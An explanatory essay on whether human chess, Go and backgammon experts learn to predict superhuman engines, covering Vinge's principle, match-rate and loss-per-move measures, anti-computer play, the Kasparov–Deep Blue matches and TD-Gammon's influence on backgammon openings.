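# Do human experts learn to predict stronger-than-human game engines?

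## What it means to predict a stronger player

Chess, Go and backgammon are two-player board games in which computer programs now outplay every human. Such a program, called an engine, takes a position and returns a move and a score that estimates who is ahead. Deep Blue, an IBM machine, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) dates definitively superhuman chess to 2005. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, in March 2016. Professionals have continued to play these games, and many have spent years playing against engines and studying with them.

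It is not obvious what experts learn from studying a stronger engine. They might learn a predictive model of it, which would let them say in advance what it will do, even in positions unlike the ones they studied. Or they might learn only local heuristics, which are rules about engine play that work in familiar positions and fail elsewhere, often without warning. An observer can take a long time to tell which of these an expert has learned. The difference matters beyond games because people increasingly have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task, and chess players have been in that situation longer than almost anyone.

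### How an engine chooses a move

Chess players try to trap the enemy king on a board of 64 squares. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Backgammon players race their pieces around a track, rolling dice to determine how far they can move. Nobody can examine every continuation in any of these games. A chess player has 20 legal moves at the start and usually more later, and each allows a similar number of replies.

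Engines choose moves by search and evaluation. In the simplest kind of search, the program lists its own moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, and scores each position at the end of this tree. It then works backwards, assuming that both sides choose what is best for them, to find the move that leaves it best off against the strongest reply. It searches one half-move deep (a half-move is one move by one player), then two, then three. According to the developers' guide to Stockfish, a free chess engine, a full search of this kind would stall at a depth of perhaps eight to ten half-moves, even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish therefore discards most branches and follows a few much further. At a depth of 50, it considers about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. As a result, it can miss a short checkmate that the slower, complete search would have found.

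The number at the end of each branch is the evaluation. Chess engines traditionally measured it in pawns, so +1 meant an advantage worth one pawn. In Stockfish, +1 now means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent, and 0 means an almost certain draw. Go engines usually report a probability of winning or a lead in points.

In 2020 Stockfish still evaluated positions using rules that human experts had written. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned its evaluation through self-play. It began with random moves and used the results of its games to train a neural network that scores positions. Leela Chess Zero is a free program of the same design. The two approaches have since partly merged, because the developers of Stockfish 18 trained its network on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had scored. Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the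 best hardware and is stronger than any human even on old hardware. Its 2026 successor, Stockfish 19, is stronger still. The developers say it has become almost impossible to give the engine a human-style rating, since a human would first have to win and draw at least a handful of games against it.

### Four things an expert might predict

"Predicting the engine" can mean naming its next move, estimating its evaluation of a position (for example, that it will give White 60%), forecasting the result of the game, or picking out the positions in which it will make a mistake.

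A person can have one of these abilities without another, and predicting the result is the clearest example. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He could predict either man's next move only by guessing the best move himself, so he would give the same answer for both, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn, but can be sure of arriving because they know the destination and the friend's competence as a driver.

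Readers of the essay objected that unpredictable steps can lead to a predictable outcome without any intelligence. A pinball takes an unpredictable path to a predictable hole, and a thermostat holds a room at 20°C though nobody can say when the heating will switch on. The thermostat comparison seems right, and makes the pattern somewhat less mysterious. The pinball comparison is weaker, as another reader pointed out, because one can work out where the ball ends up from the probabilities of each bounce, but could not work out that Kasparov wins from the probabilities of each of his moves.

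Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with an invented player, RandomBlue. Suppose that at each turn an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, yet the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue suggests that it has found something good, while a surprising move by RandomBlue suggests that it has randomly picked a bad move.

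A correct forecast of the result shows little about how well an expert understands the engine. When the sides start level, anyone who has heard of Stockfish can predict that it will beat a human. The forecast becomes hard, and therefore informative, only when the human gets a head start and the expert has to judge how large it must be to offset the engine's strength.

Knowing about an engine's errors is also different from being able to predict its moves. A player who understands that Stockfish discards most branches can suspect that it will sometimes overlook a short mate, yet be unable to name its moves in ordinary play. RandomBlue illustrates the habit of taking each surprising move as a sign of hidden strength. That habit is sound when the engine is playing well, but it would also lead an expert to explain away a blunder.

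### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot write down the thoughts of a character cleverer than the author. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this into the claim that, in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

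Anyone who could name the move Deep Blue would make in every position could play those moves, and so play as well as Deep Blue. It follows that a person who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict its move in every position. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction for superintelligent systems. A person who could predict all of such a system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system, which by definition no person is.

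The argument holds only under several conditions. The game must be complicated. People already know perfect play in noughts and crosses, so a superhuman player could not surprise them. The person must also predict without aid, as Arbital's article mentions in passing. One reader of that article asks whether a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. This is possible in principle, but computers search too fast for a person to match in practice. A person who checked one position a second, without sleep, would need almost sixteen years to get through what Stockfish 18 can search in one second.

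The condition that matters most for human experts is "every position", because the argument rules out complete prediction but sets no limit on partial prediction. A large gap in strength need not mean a low rate of correct guesses, since the gap can depend on a few moves. The computer scientist Regan (2012) remarks in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* that one blunder in 200 moves can ruin a player's tournament, even though the player was reliable 99.5% of the time. Similarly, someone might predict 199 of an engine's 200 moves and still lose to it because of the one they missed.

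Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible. He also suggests a rule of thumb, that the surprise should grow in proportion to the difference in intelligence. The little evidence that bears on this does not fit well. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared the moves of online chess players with those of Stockfish at different search depths. Players with a rating of about 1900, well above the site's average of 1525, chose the same move as the depth-5 version 35.4% of the time, and the same move as the much stronger depth-15 version 41.1% of the time. Moving further from the humans in strength brought the engine closer to them in its choices. (These players were choosing their own moves and not guessing the engine's, so the comparison is indirect.)

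Vinge's principle also allows for a player recognising a good move after someone has shown it. Checking is often easier than finding, so a player who would never have discovered a ten-move checkmate can follow it on the board and see that it works. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives an example where recognition fails. An eleventh-century builder who saw a drawing of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because the physics behind it was unknown. In board games, players know the rules and can see the whole position, but a move may be good only because of what happens in thousands of branches, and then nobody can explain the reason briefly enough for a person to check it. Recognition should work best for moves with a short, forced justification and worst for quiet moves whose benefit arrives late.

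Unpredictability does not imply greater strength. According to the same Arbital article, a program can be unpredictable but weaker than a human overall because it looks for moves where humans do not. An expert who is often surprised by an engine has learned that it plays differently, but needs other evidence to conclude that it is stronger.

### Match rate and loss per move

Researchers have mostly used game records to measure how close people come to engines. The simplest measure is the match rate, the share of a player's moves that match the engine's first choice. It treats all other moves alike, whether they are almost as good as the engine's choice or blunders.

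Loss per move repairs this. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, call their version the Human-AI Gap. For each position they let a Go engine choose a move, and then compare two evaluations, both from the engine:

loss = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move)

Here V is the value of a position to the player who has just moved. If the engine's move leaves that player with a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move leaves 52%, the loss is 3 percentage points. If the two moves are the same, the loss is zero. Over 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020, the mean loss was 3.49 percentage points and the median 1.68. The mean is about twice the median because a minority of bad moves accounts for much of the total loss, which a match rate cannot show.

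Players with the same match rate can lose different numbers of points, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a Go player makes 120 moves in a game and matches the engine on 40% of them, which gives 48 matches and 72 deviations. If each deviation loses 0.2 points of territory, the player loses 14.4 points over the game, about twice the compensation White receives for moving second. That averages 0.12 points per move. If another player also deviates 72 times, but 70 of those deviations lose 0.05 points each and two lose 10 points each, the match rate is still 40% but the total loss is 23.5 points.

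A 40% match rate is also less useful than it sounds for predicting a sequence of moves. If a player could predict each of the engine's moves in advance with that accuracy, and the predictions were independent, they would get ten in a row right about once in 9,500 tries. A player who tried to work out an engine's plan by predicting its moves one at a time would usually go wrong almost immediately.

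Real calls are not independent, because many moves are obvious to everyone. When one side captures a piece, the other usually has to recapture, and a beginner will match the engine on that move as reliably as a champion. Regan met this problem in 2006, when accusers claimed that Vladimir Kramnik had used an engine in the world championship match. Kramnik had matched the engine Fritz 9 on 29 of the last 32 moves of one game, but 21 of the 32 were completely forced, and in five more several moves were equally good. Of the other six, Kramnik matched four and made clear mistakes on two, which Regan judged indistinguishable from chance.

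The same correction changes the invented example. If 24 of the 120 moves were forced and the player found them all, the other 24 matches came from 96 open positions, so the informative match rate is 25%. At that rate, ten correct calls in a row on open positions would happen about once in a million tries. Regan uses the values of all the available moves and the player's rating to calculate how many matches an honest player of that strength would be expected to produce, and then looks only at the excess. For 71 moves from games in which one party later confessed to cheating, the expected match rate was 60.1% and the actual rate was 71.8%. That excess was barely significant, but the player's average error, a form of loss per move, stood out much more clearly.

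Obvious moves also narrow the range of match rates, because weaker players find them too. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that players rated 1900 matched Stockfish at depth 15 only 5 percentage points more often than players rated 1100, even though the usual rating formula gives a player with an 800-point advantage an expected score of about 99%.

Disagreement between engines limits how high a player's match rate can be expected to go. In the same study, Leela's strongest version and Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move in 47% of positions. Stockfish at depth 11 and Stockfish at depth 15, which are the same program with different amounts of search, agreed only 69% of the time. A human who matches one engine on half of all moves may therefore be as close to it as another superhuman engine is. These figures are from 2020, and the two engines may agree more today because Stockfish's network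 now learns from Leela's scores. Even so, 100% should not be read as a perfect player's score. Loss per move suffers less from this problem, because two good moves lose about the same amount, but it includes the engine's mistakes. A player who correctly spots an error in the engine's evaluation and acts on it will look worse by this measure. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) treats engine scores as a reliable measure but not as the truth, because nobody has solved chess.

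The most serious problem is that both measures record what people play, not what they expect the engine to play. A Go player may know which move the engine would choose but avoid it for fear of mishandling the complications that follow. Another may play the engine's move for a bad reason. A player who consults an engine can also match its moves without having any expectation or learning anything. Shin and colleagues examined the game of a professional who later admitted to having used an engine, and found a mean loss of 1.02 percentage points over the first 50 moves, against 2.35 in the same player's other games.

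Strong play and good prediction are separate skills in machines too. Stockfish and Leela are vastly stronger than the amateurs in the 2020 study, but they correctly predicted the amateurs' moves at most 46% of the time. Maia, a network that ran without any search, reached 52.9% because the researchers had trained it to predict moves in amateur games.

### Telling a predictive model from local heuristics

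A direct test would ask the expert to commit to a prediction before the engine moves. Readers of "Solitaire Chess", a magazine column that Regan describes, already do this with masters' games. They cover up a game, guess each move by one side, and score points for the right move and fewer for reasonable alternatives. An engine could easily take the master's place. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested choosing moves and predicting them separately. In one experiment people chose moves in unfamiliar board games, and in another they judged how likely other players were to make each move. The same design would work for experts and engines, though the results do not carry over because the participants were novices predicting other novices.

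A high score in such a test would not be enough to establish a predictive model. A player who has noticed that the engine nearly always advances the pawn at the edge of the board in one opening could predict that move repeatedly without really understanding the engine's play. The test therefore needs to include unfamiliar positions. Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, removes memorised openings but leaves the rest of chess intact. Researchers already use it to check whether language models' apparent skill is more than recall, and *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* sorts positions by how close they are to a model's training data. Researchers could test a professional in the same way, by sorting positions by their distance from the openings the player has studied. As that distance grows, accuracy should decline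 gradually if the player has a predictive model, but drop sharply where the familiar patterns end if the player relies on local heuristics.

An expert's confidence should drop when their accuracy does. A forecaster is calibrated if the moves given a 70% chance are played about 70% of the time. Arbital's discussion of Deep Blue notes that calibration alone isn't enough, since a person who gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance is sure to be calibrated but hasn't picked out any move as more likely than the rest. Forecasts also need to be sharp, meaning that they put most of the probability on a few moves. A standard scoring rule measures both qualities by averaging −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the move the engine then played. Lower scores are better. The uniform forecast over 20 moves scores 4.3 bits per move, while an expert who gives 40% to the move played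 scores 1.3. A player who relies on local heuristics will tend to make sharp forecasts in every position, but they will be calibrated only in familiar ones. This makes the player's score worse, because a confident miss raises the average far more than a hesitant one.

An expert with a predictive model should also be able to say, before seeing any analysis, in which kinds of position the engine's move or evaluation should not be trusted, and be right more often than chance. Rules learned from watching an engine win are of little help, since they come from positions in which it was right. This is probably the hardest of the tests, and it is the most important one for anyone who has to depend on the engine.

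Few researchers have run any of these tests on people. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped 84 studies of chess from 2023 to 2026, of which 38 involved human players. Fourteen of those 38 assessed move quality or agreement with an engine, eight examined calibration, risk or uncertainty, and one examined generalisation or memorisation. Of the 28 studies of language models, 13 tested whether the skill carried over to unfamiliar material.

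## Playing against chess computers, 1968 to 2008

Vinge's principle limits what a weaker player can predict about a stronger one. For most of the forty years after 1968, the best humans were stronger than chess computers or about equal to them, so the principle did not rule out grandmasters predicting what the computers would do. Many players tried to make such predictions, mostly to help them win games.

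In 1968 the computer scientist John McCarthy remarked that within ten years a program would beat David Levy, that year's Scottish champion. Levy bet that it would not. According to *The History of Computer Chess*, the stake was £500, when Levy earned £895 a year. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying there was no point in a formal match before 1977, because no program was good enough. In August 1978 he played CHESS 4.7, a program running on a mainframe, in Toronto and won. The program scored 1½ points. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives Levy 3½, but a table in Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* counts six games, which would give him 4½.

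Levy made solid moves, avoided sharp exchanges, and waited for the program to damage its own position because it had no plan. It is unclear how much this method helped him. Regan estimated each side's rating from the quality of its moves alone, and got 2280 for Levy and 2120 for the program. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 160 points higher should score about 72% of the points, which is roughly what Levy scored. So he may have won simply because he was the better player, although the margins of error exceed 400 points on each side.

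Another contest, in 1978, came closer to testing prediction. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had computed perfect play for the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Players took for granted that the defending rook must stay close to its king, but the computed defence often sent the rook far away and held out for up to 31 moves. Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win against it within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Browne failed, but after studying the ending extensively, he had learned enough to beat the perfect defence on his second try, capturing the rook on move 50, the last move allowed.

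### How anti-computer play worked

A program of this period searched to a more or less fixed depth and then scored the positions it reached. If it looked ten half-moves ahead, an attack that would win a piece on the fourteenth did not affect its choice of move. The chess programmer Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in 1973. A human who prepared an attack slowly enough could make it unstoppable before the program's search reached it.

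Programmers knew about the problem early and extended the search through captures and checks until the position became quiet. That helped, but a program can still score a quiet position wrongly. Regan gives an endgame in which White can trade queen for rook, win Black's queen with a knight fork, and end up a bishop and a knight ahead. Nobody is in check and Black has nothing to capture, so a program may stop there and score the position at six or seven pawns in White's favour. But Black then moves the king forward, attacks the bishop and knight together, and wins one of them, which leaves a drawn game. White can also give several extra checks before the trade. Each check and reply uses up two half-moves of search, so the king move that refutes White's plan falls further beyond the search depth while the score stays high.

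Evaluation was the other weakness. Programs added up material, counting a knight or bishop as a little over three pawns, a rook as about five and a queen as about nine, then adjusted the total for factors such as mobility and king safety. These adjustments were crude compared with a master's judgement. A rook is worth about five pawns because it can usually move along open lines. If the pawns lock together and no line opens, it is worth much less, but programs still counted it as nearly five.

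Closed positions, in which the pawns block each other, exposed both faults. They offer few captures or checks to calculate, plans take dozens of moves, and the standard piece values are misleading. Masters therefore closed the position whenever they could. They had learned where the machine would go wrong, but not necessarily which move it would play next.

The most extravagant example came in 2008, when the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in an online game with three minutes per side and no added time. Copeland, a chess master who watched these contests live, describes the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. It began with the Grob, a weak opening that Nakamura did not try to punish. Instead he let Rybka gain space until the pawns had blocked the whole board, then gave up both rooks for lesser pieces. Rybka's evaluation now showed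 it winning, although it had no way to break through the pawns.

In chess, either side may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Engines score a draw as zero, so an engine that evaluates its position as well ahead will make almost any pawn move rather than let the fifty moves run out. Rybka pushed a pawn that it should have left alone. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops for fun, and gave checkmate on move 271. *Nakamura CRUSHES Rybka in 271 Moves (+ Video)*, by michechess89, gives the same length, opening and time limit. Three minutes over 271 moves is about two-thirds of a second per move, so Nakamura cannot have calculated much. He relied on predicting that Rybka would eventually open the position to its own disadvantage, and he only needed to understand one feature of its scoring to predict that.

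The speed helped him, since by Copeland's account Rybka was very short of time when it went wrong. Practice also helped, as Copeland remembers masters finding these strategies by trial and error against an engine that repeated the same strategic mistakes in game after game. In February of the same year, *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008) passed on a reader's report of Nakamura giving up a piece or two for a blockade and drawing under the fifty-move rule. The computer was rated 3600 and he was rated 3300, so he gained points with every draw. By the dating given earlier, engines had been superhuman for about three years. A local heuristic can evidently beat a superhuman engine, provided the human can choose the kind of position and the engine does not change.

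### Kasparov and Deep Blue, 1997

Kasparov had a good record against machines. He won both his games against Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, in 1989, and he beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the last game of that match, he slowly built up his position until the computer's pieces were jammed in a corner and had no useful moves.

Kasparov knew little about the machine he would face in the rematch. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the event, outsiders had learned that IBM had remade its chess chips and that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time since August 1996 on testing the machine and improving its chess knowledge. Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue, says in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the team roughly doubled the machine's speed and added many features that the chips could recognise in a position. It now searched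 100 to 200 million positions a second, to a depth of six to eight moves by each side and far deeper in some lines.

Kasparov won the first game. Near the end Deep Blue, already losing, made a rook move that hastened its defeat. In Foo's radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014), Campbell explained that the program had found a move that would prolong the game, but a bug replaced it with a random one. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. Boyd, an engineer at the University of Houston, reports the statistician Nate Silver's argument that Kasparov took it as a sign of superior intelligence. If so, Deep Blue had acted like RandomBlue, the invented player whose surprises mean nothing. But Kasparov's spokesman, Mig Greengard, told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him.

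Some retellings simplify the story. Finley, writing for Wired, attributes to the bug a move that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had praised as "incredibly refined", a way of defending while ahead. Deep Blue was losing when it played the rook move, so Seirawan cannot have been describing that one. His description fits a move from the second game, which none of Deep Blue's builders has attributed to a bug.

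The misprediction in the second game is much better documented. At move 36 Deep Blue had a clear advantage. The Independent's *Chess* column reported that everyone expected it to bring its queen to b6, which would win pawns. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns and placed its bishop on e4, where it stifled Black's play. Greengard says that Kasparov knew of lures that computers always took, had set one here, and was very disoriented when the machine declined it. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) reports that Kasparov wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". He also suspected that a strong human had intervened, and accused IBM of cheating.

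Kasparov seems to have reasoned that computers take material, and that because this one had not, it was no ordinary computer. His first premise was wrong. After the greedy queen move, Black's best defence is to give up two pawns and then push a third to e4, with counterplay. That push comes on the sixth half-move, and Deep Blue routinely looked twelve to sixteen half-moves ahead, so it needed no sense of danger to find the drawback. In *Deep Blue*, an online discussion of the game, somebody posted another program's search of the same position. After examining 6.4 billion positions, that program preferred the pawn exchange and expected the bishop move to follow it. Deep Blue could examine that many in about a minute, though two programs' counts are not strictly comparable. In the paper *Deep Blue*, the machine's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), attribute its success to fast special-purpose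 chips, many processors working in parallel, search extensions and a complex evaluation function.

Kasparov then made the opposite mistake. Late in the game Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square, and Kasparov, playing Black, could have drawn with an endless series of checks. He resigned instead, and friends told him about the draw the next morning. Campbell's theory is that he assumed the machine could not have allowed it. Greengard more or less agrees, saying that Kasparov would have tried his luck against a human but that "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". This is plausible, but the draw was also so hard to find that Kasparov might have missed it against anybody. One participant in the online discussion recalls that several people spent all night with every computer they had before they could convince others that the draw was there.

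The closed position did not help Kasparov either. He had picked a closed opening partly because he thought the computer would struggle to find a plan in it. The Independent observed that computers do play such positions badly, but only when nothing is happening. Kasparov had apparently not noticed that condition. In this game there was something to do on one wing, and the blocked centre made it easier for the machine to concentrate there.

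He drew the next three games, opening the first of them with an eccentric pawn move to take the machine out of its stored openings. He then lost the sixth game in 19 moves and lost the match 3½–2½. Campbell had thought the match would most likely be drawn, and he still expected that going into the last game.

### Chess computers as training partners

World champions are a small sample, but *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) examines how chess computers affected tournament players in general. Home machines went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but Soviet players had almost no access to them until 1989. The study compares how individual players' results changed in the two regions between 1970 and 2000, using Soviet players as a control group until they got machines too. Its main analysis covers 19,285 players.

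Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points, enough to raise the expected score against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. Loss per move also fell, but the drop was not statistically reliable. The effect was larger in games between the two regions, at 6 percentage points more wins. Ratings may understate the gain because they are relative, so when a whole region improves, its players gain few extra points from playing one another.

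The timing supports the explanation. The regions followed the same trend before 1977, Western players pulled ahead while only they had machines, and the gap closed after 1989. The Iron Curtain also fell in 1989, which changed much else in Soviet chess, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for more specific evidence. Early machines always opened the same way as White, which made them dull opponents, so people mostly took White themselves. Western players' loss per move did fall more in their games as White than in their games as Black, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also has data only on where people lived, not on who used a machine, so the effect on actual users was probably larger than the average.

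Players gained most when the best machine on sale had a higher rating than they did. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because a machine helps by making replies the player could not anticipate. That is a reasonable interpretation, and if it is correct, a machine is no longer useful as a teacher once the student can predict its moves. But they inferred predictability from ratings and did not ask anyone to predict a move.

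Chess computers were good substitutes for human opponents on the whole. The benefit of having one was about a quarter smaller where a country had one standard deviation more chess events per player, as one would expect if computers were replacing scarce human partners. Players whom the machines outranked also entered fewer tournaments. But the machines did not provide practice against human lapses. When an opponent blundered, players without access to computers became about 32 percentage points more likely to win, and players with access about 30. The gap is small, and part of it could arise because players with access won more often anyway and had less room to gain. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute it to training against computers, which do not tire or lose concentration, so people who trained with them met fewer careless errors. Levy and Nakamura showed that the machines did make mistakes,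 but these were systematic, and skill at exploiting them may not carry over to games against a tired human.

### Why the rules expired

Levy played one more machine, Deep Thought, in 1989 and lost 4–0. He had not competed seriously for more than ten years, so the result reflects his form as well as Deep Thought's strength. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the machine's operator later told him that the team had added 30 new terms to the program's evaluation function before the match. Any knowledge Levy had of earlier programs may therefore have been less useful against this one.

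The horizon moved further ahead as computers got faster and, even more, as search improved. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves. According to Regan, discarding lines that provably cannot matter reduces the work to the equivalent of about six moves at each step, and later shortcuts brought this below two. A computer a thousand times faster looks not quite four half-moves further ahead if it must consider six moves at each step, but ten further if it must consider only two. A slow attack that lay beyond one version's horizon could therefore fall within the next version's.

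Players also helped make their own rules less useful. Benjamin and other grandmasters played against Deep Blue to find its weaknesses and described them to the engineers, who could often correct them. Opening tricks also became less effective, but for a different reason. In one game of the 1996 match, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its stored openings, yet it still reproduced known theory up to move 13 using statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games. Kasparov gained little by leaving known opening theory in 1997.

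Specialists also could not predict how quickly chess computers would improve. In 1990 Berliner and colleagues concluded from experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Deep Thought's builders projected that deeper search would lead to a rating of 3400. Regan places Deep Blue between the two forecasts.

His estimates of move quality give a rough idea of how long the humans scored better against computers than the quality of their moves would predict. The expected scores below come from applying the usual rating formula to his figures.

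| Year | Match | Human's move quality | Machine's move quality | Human's expected score | Human's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov–Deep Blue | 2610 | 2915 | 15% | 67% |
| 1997 | Kasparov–Deep Blue | 2585 | 2850 | 18% | 42% |
| 2002 | Kramnik–Deep Fritz | 2885 | 3055 | 27% | 50% |
| 2003 | Kasparov–Deep Junior | 2750 | 2855 | 35% | 50% |
| 2003 | Kasparov–X3D Fritz | 2475 | 2955 | 6% | 50% |
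| 2005 | Adams–Hydra | 2825 | 3160 | 13% | 8% |
| 2006 | Kramnik–Deep Fritz | 2740 | 2985 | 20% | 33% |

Until 2003 the humans scored well above expectation every time, probably in part because of anti-computer play. In 2002 Kramnik won two games by patiently building long-term advantages, then lost the sixth after sacrificing a piece for an attack, the kind of play the rules warned against. But Regan used Rybka as the judge, and an engine may overlook the slow strategic errors that humans were exploiting in other engines, which would make the figures too favorable to the machines. The figures also have margins of 115 to 395 points. Michael Adams's score of half a point out of six in 2005 was a clear defeat regardless of these figures, and grandmasters who play strong engines today usually get a head start.

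Blockades outlasted the other tricks, probably because searching deeper does little to correct a misjudged blockade. The engine finds the same useless rooks at the end of every line and overvalues them each time. Greater depth does fix a horizon problem, because the hidden threat eventually comes within range. A player needed to know why both tricks worked to guess which would fail first, and even then could not have guessed when. The player would also still have needed to find out what the programmers had changed since the last game.

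## Studying with engines in chess and backgammon, 1992 to 2019

As anti-computer tricks stopped working, players increasingly learned from engines. Backgammon players started early. By 1992 they had a program whose moves were worth copying, when the best chess players still expected to beat computers.

### How TD-Gammon learned

Search works badly in backgammon. Two dice can fall in 21 distinct ways, and a player has about 20 legal moves for each, so every half-move multiplies the number of continuations by several hundred, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A program therefore has to judge positions well without looking far ahead. Gerald Tesauro of IBM first trained a neural network, Neurogammon, on games between experts. Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the method in full.

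The network takes in a position and estimates how likely each side is to win, and to win double. It scores the position after every legal move and picks the best. After each half-move the training procedure compares the new estimate with the one before it and adjusts the network's weights, w:

change in w = α (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y[k], summed over k = 1 to t

Y[t] is the estimate at half-move t, and ∇Y[k] is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for position k. The constant α keeps the steps small, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a correction affects the estimates for earlier positions. If the network gives White a 50% chance at one point and 60% a half-move later, the procedure raises the estimate for the earlier position. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the final estimate, and this is the only outside information the network receives about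 who was winning.

TD-Gammon's weights were random at first, so its early games lasted hundreds or thousands of half-moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games, the network was hitting exposed pieces and building blockades. After 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the pieces played as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and later a shallow search. Against top players, version 1.0 lost by a net 13 points over 51 games in 1991, and version 2.0 lost by 7 over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

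These samples are small for a game with dice. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, had better evidence because he had analysed dozens of the program's games move by move. He told Tesauro that its positional judgement was "far better than mine". He also named the kinds of position in which it still went wrong and a person could calculate the better play, such as bringing the last pieces home past a point the opponent held. Chess computers, by contrast, calculated well but judged vague positions badly.

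Woolsey could thus say where a program that was stronger than him in most positions was likely to make mistakes. But he had worked this out after seeing its games, and the knowledge was likely to become outdated quickly. Tesauro expected that searching one half-move deeper would remove many of the endgame errors.

### An opening habit that changed twice

Players number the points of the backgammon board from their own home end, so a piece on the 24 point has the furthest to travel. For about thirty years, nearly all experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to "slot", which means moving a piece from the 6 point to the 5 point. The lone piece might be hit and sent back, but if the opponent missed it, the player could build a strong blocking point there. The alternative, "splitting", moves one of the two rearmost pieces from the 24 point to the 23 point.

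In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout in which splitting did better than slotting. In a rollout, a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the average results. A few leading players tried the split and won tournaments with it. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later rated it better to advance two back pieces from the 21 point to the 17 point, which players considered a worse point to hold. Its rollout put the difference at nearly a tenth of a point. Robertie was one of the three commentators, so even the program's closest students would probably not have predicted this move. Experts concluded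 that they had undervalued the 17 point in general, a lesson they could apply to positions they had never seen.

The lesson about the opening proved less reliable. A commercial program, Snowie 4, came out around 2002, and Silver's *Snowie 4* compares its evaluations with those of older programs. Rollouts by the older programs had never favoured the slot with a 2-1, however many were run, but Snowie 4 favoured it at almost every match score. A player who had learned that engines split would have predicted TD-Gammon and Snowie 3 correctly and Snowie 4 wrongly. Players had drawn that rule from three rolls, but NextGammon's *Backgammon Top 15 Opening Rolls* supports it for only two. It puts the split clearly ahead for a 4-1 and slightly ahead for a 5-1, but rates the two plays about equal for a 2-1, so neither play may ever have been clearly better with that roll.

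Silver also found positions where human experts had disagreed with Snowie 3 and results from its successor, Snowie 4, supported the experts. In one, Woolsey saw that a play had ranked first in the rollout but wrote that he was "not inclined to believe it". He preferred another play, which Snowie 4 ranked first. In a second case, a commentator defended a move that the older rollout had ranked lower, and Snowie 4's results supported that move. Silver picked these examples, so they show that experts could sometimes spot an engine's error before better evidence was available, but not how often such judgments were right.

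Snowie 4 also made mistakes. Its quick evaluation rated one tournament player's move as a blunder that lost 0.125 points. Silver objected that the program's top-ranked move reduced the number of rolls that would free a trapped piece, from 13 to 11. A rollout supported the objection: the player's move was within 0.005 points of the best, while the program's was 0.084 points worse than the best. A person could check Silver's reason by counting dice rolls, which is rarely possible in the vague positions where Woolsey thought engines were strongest.

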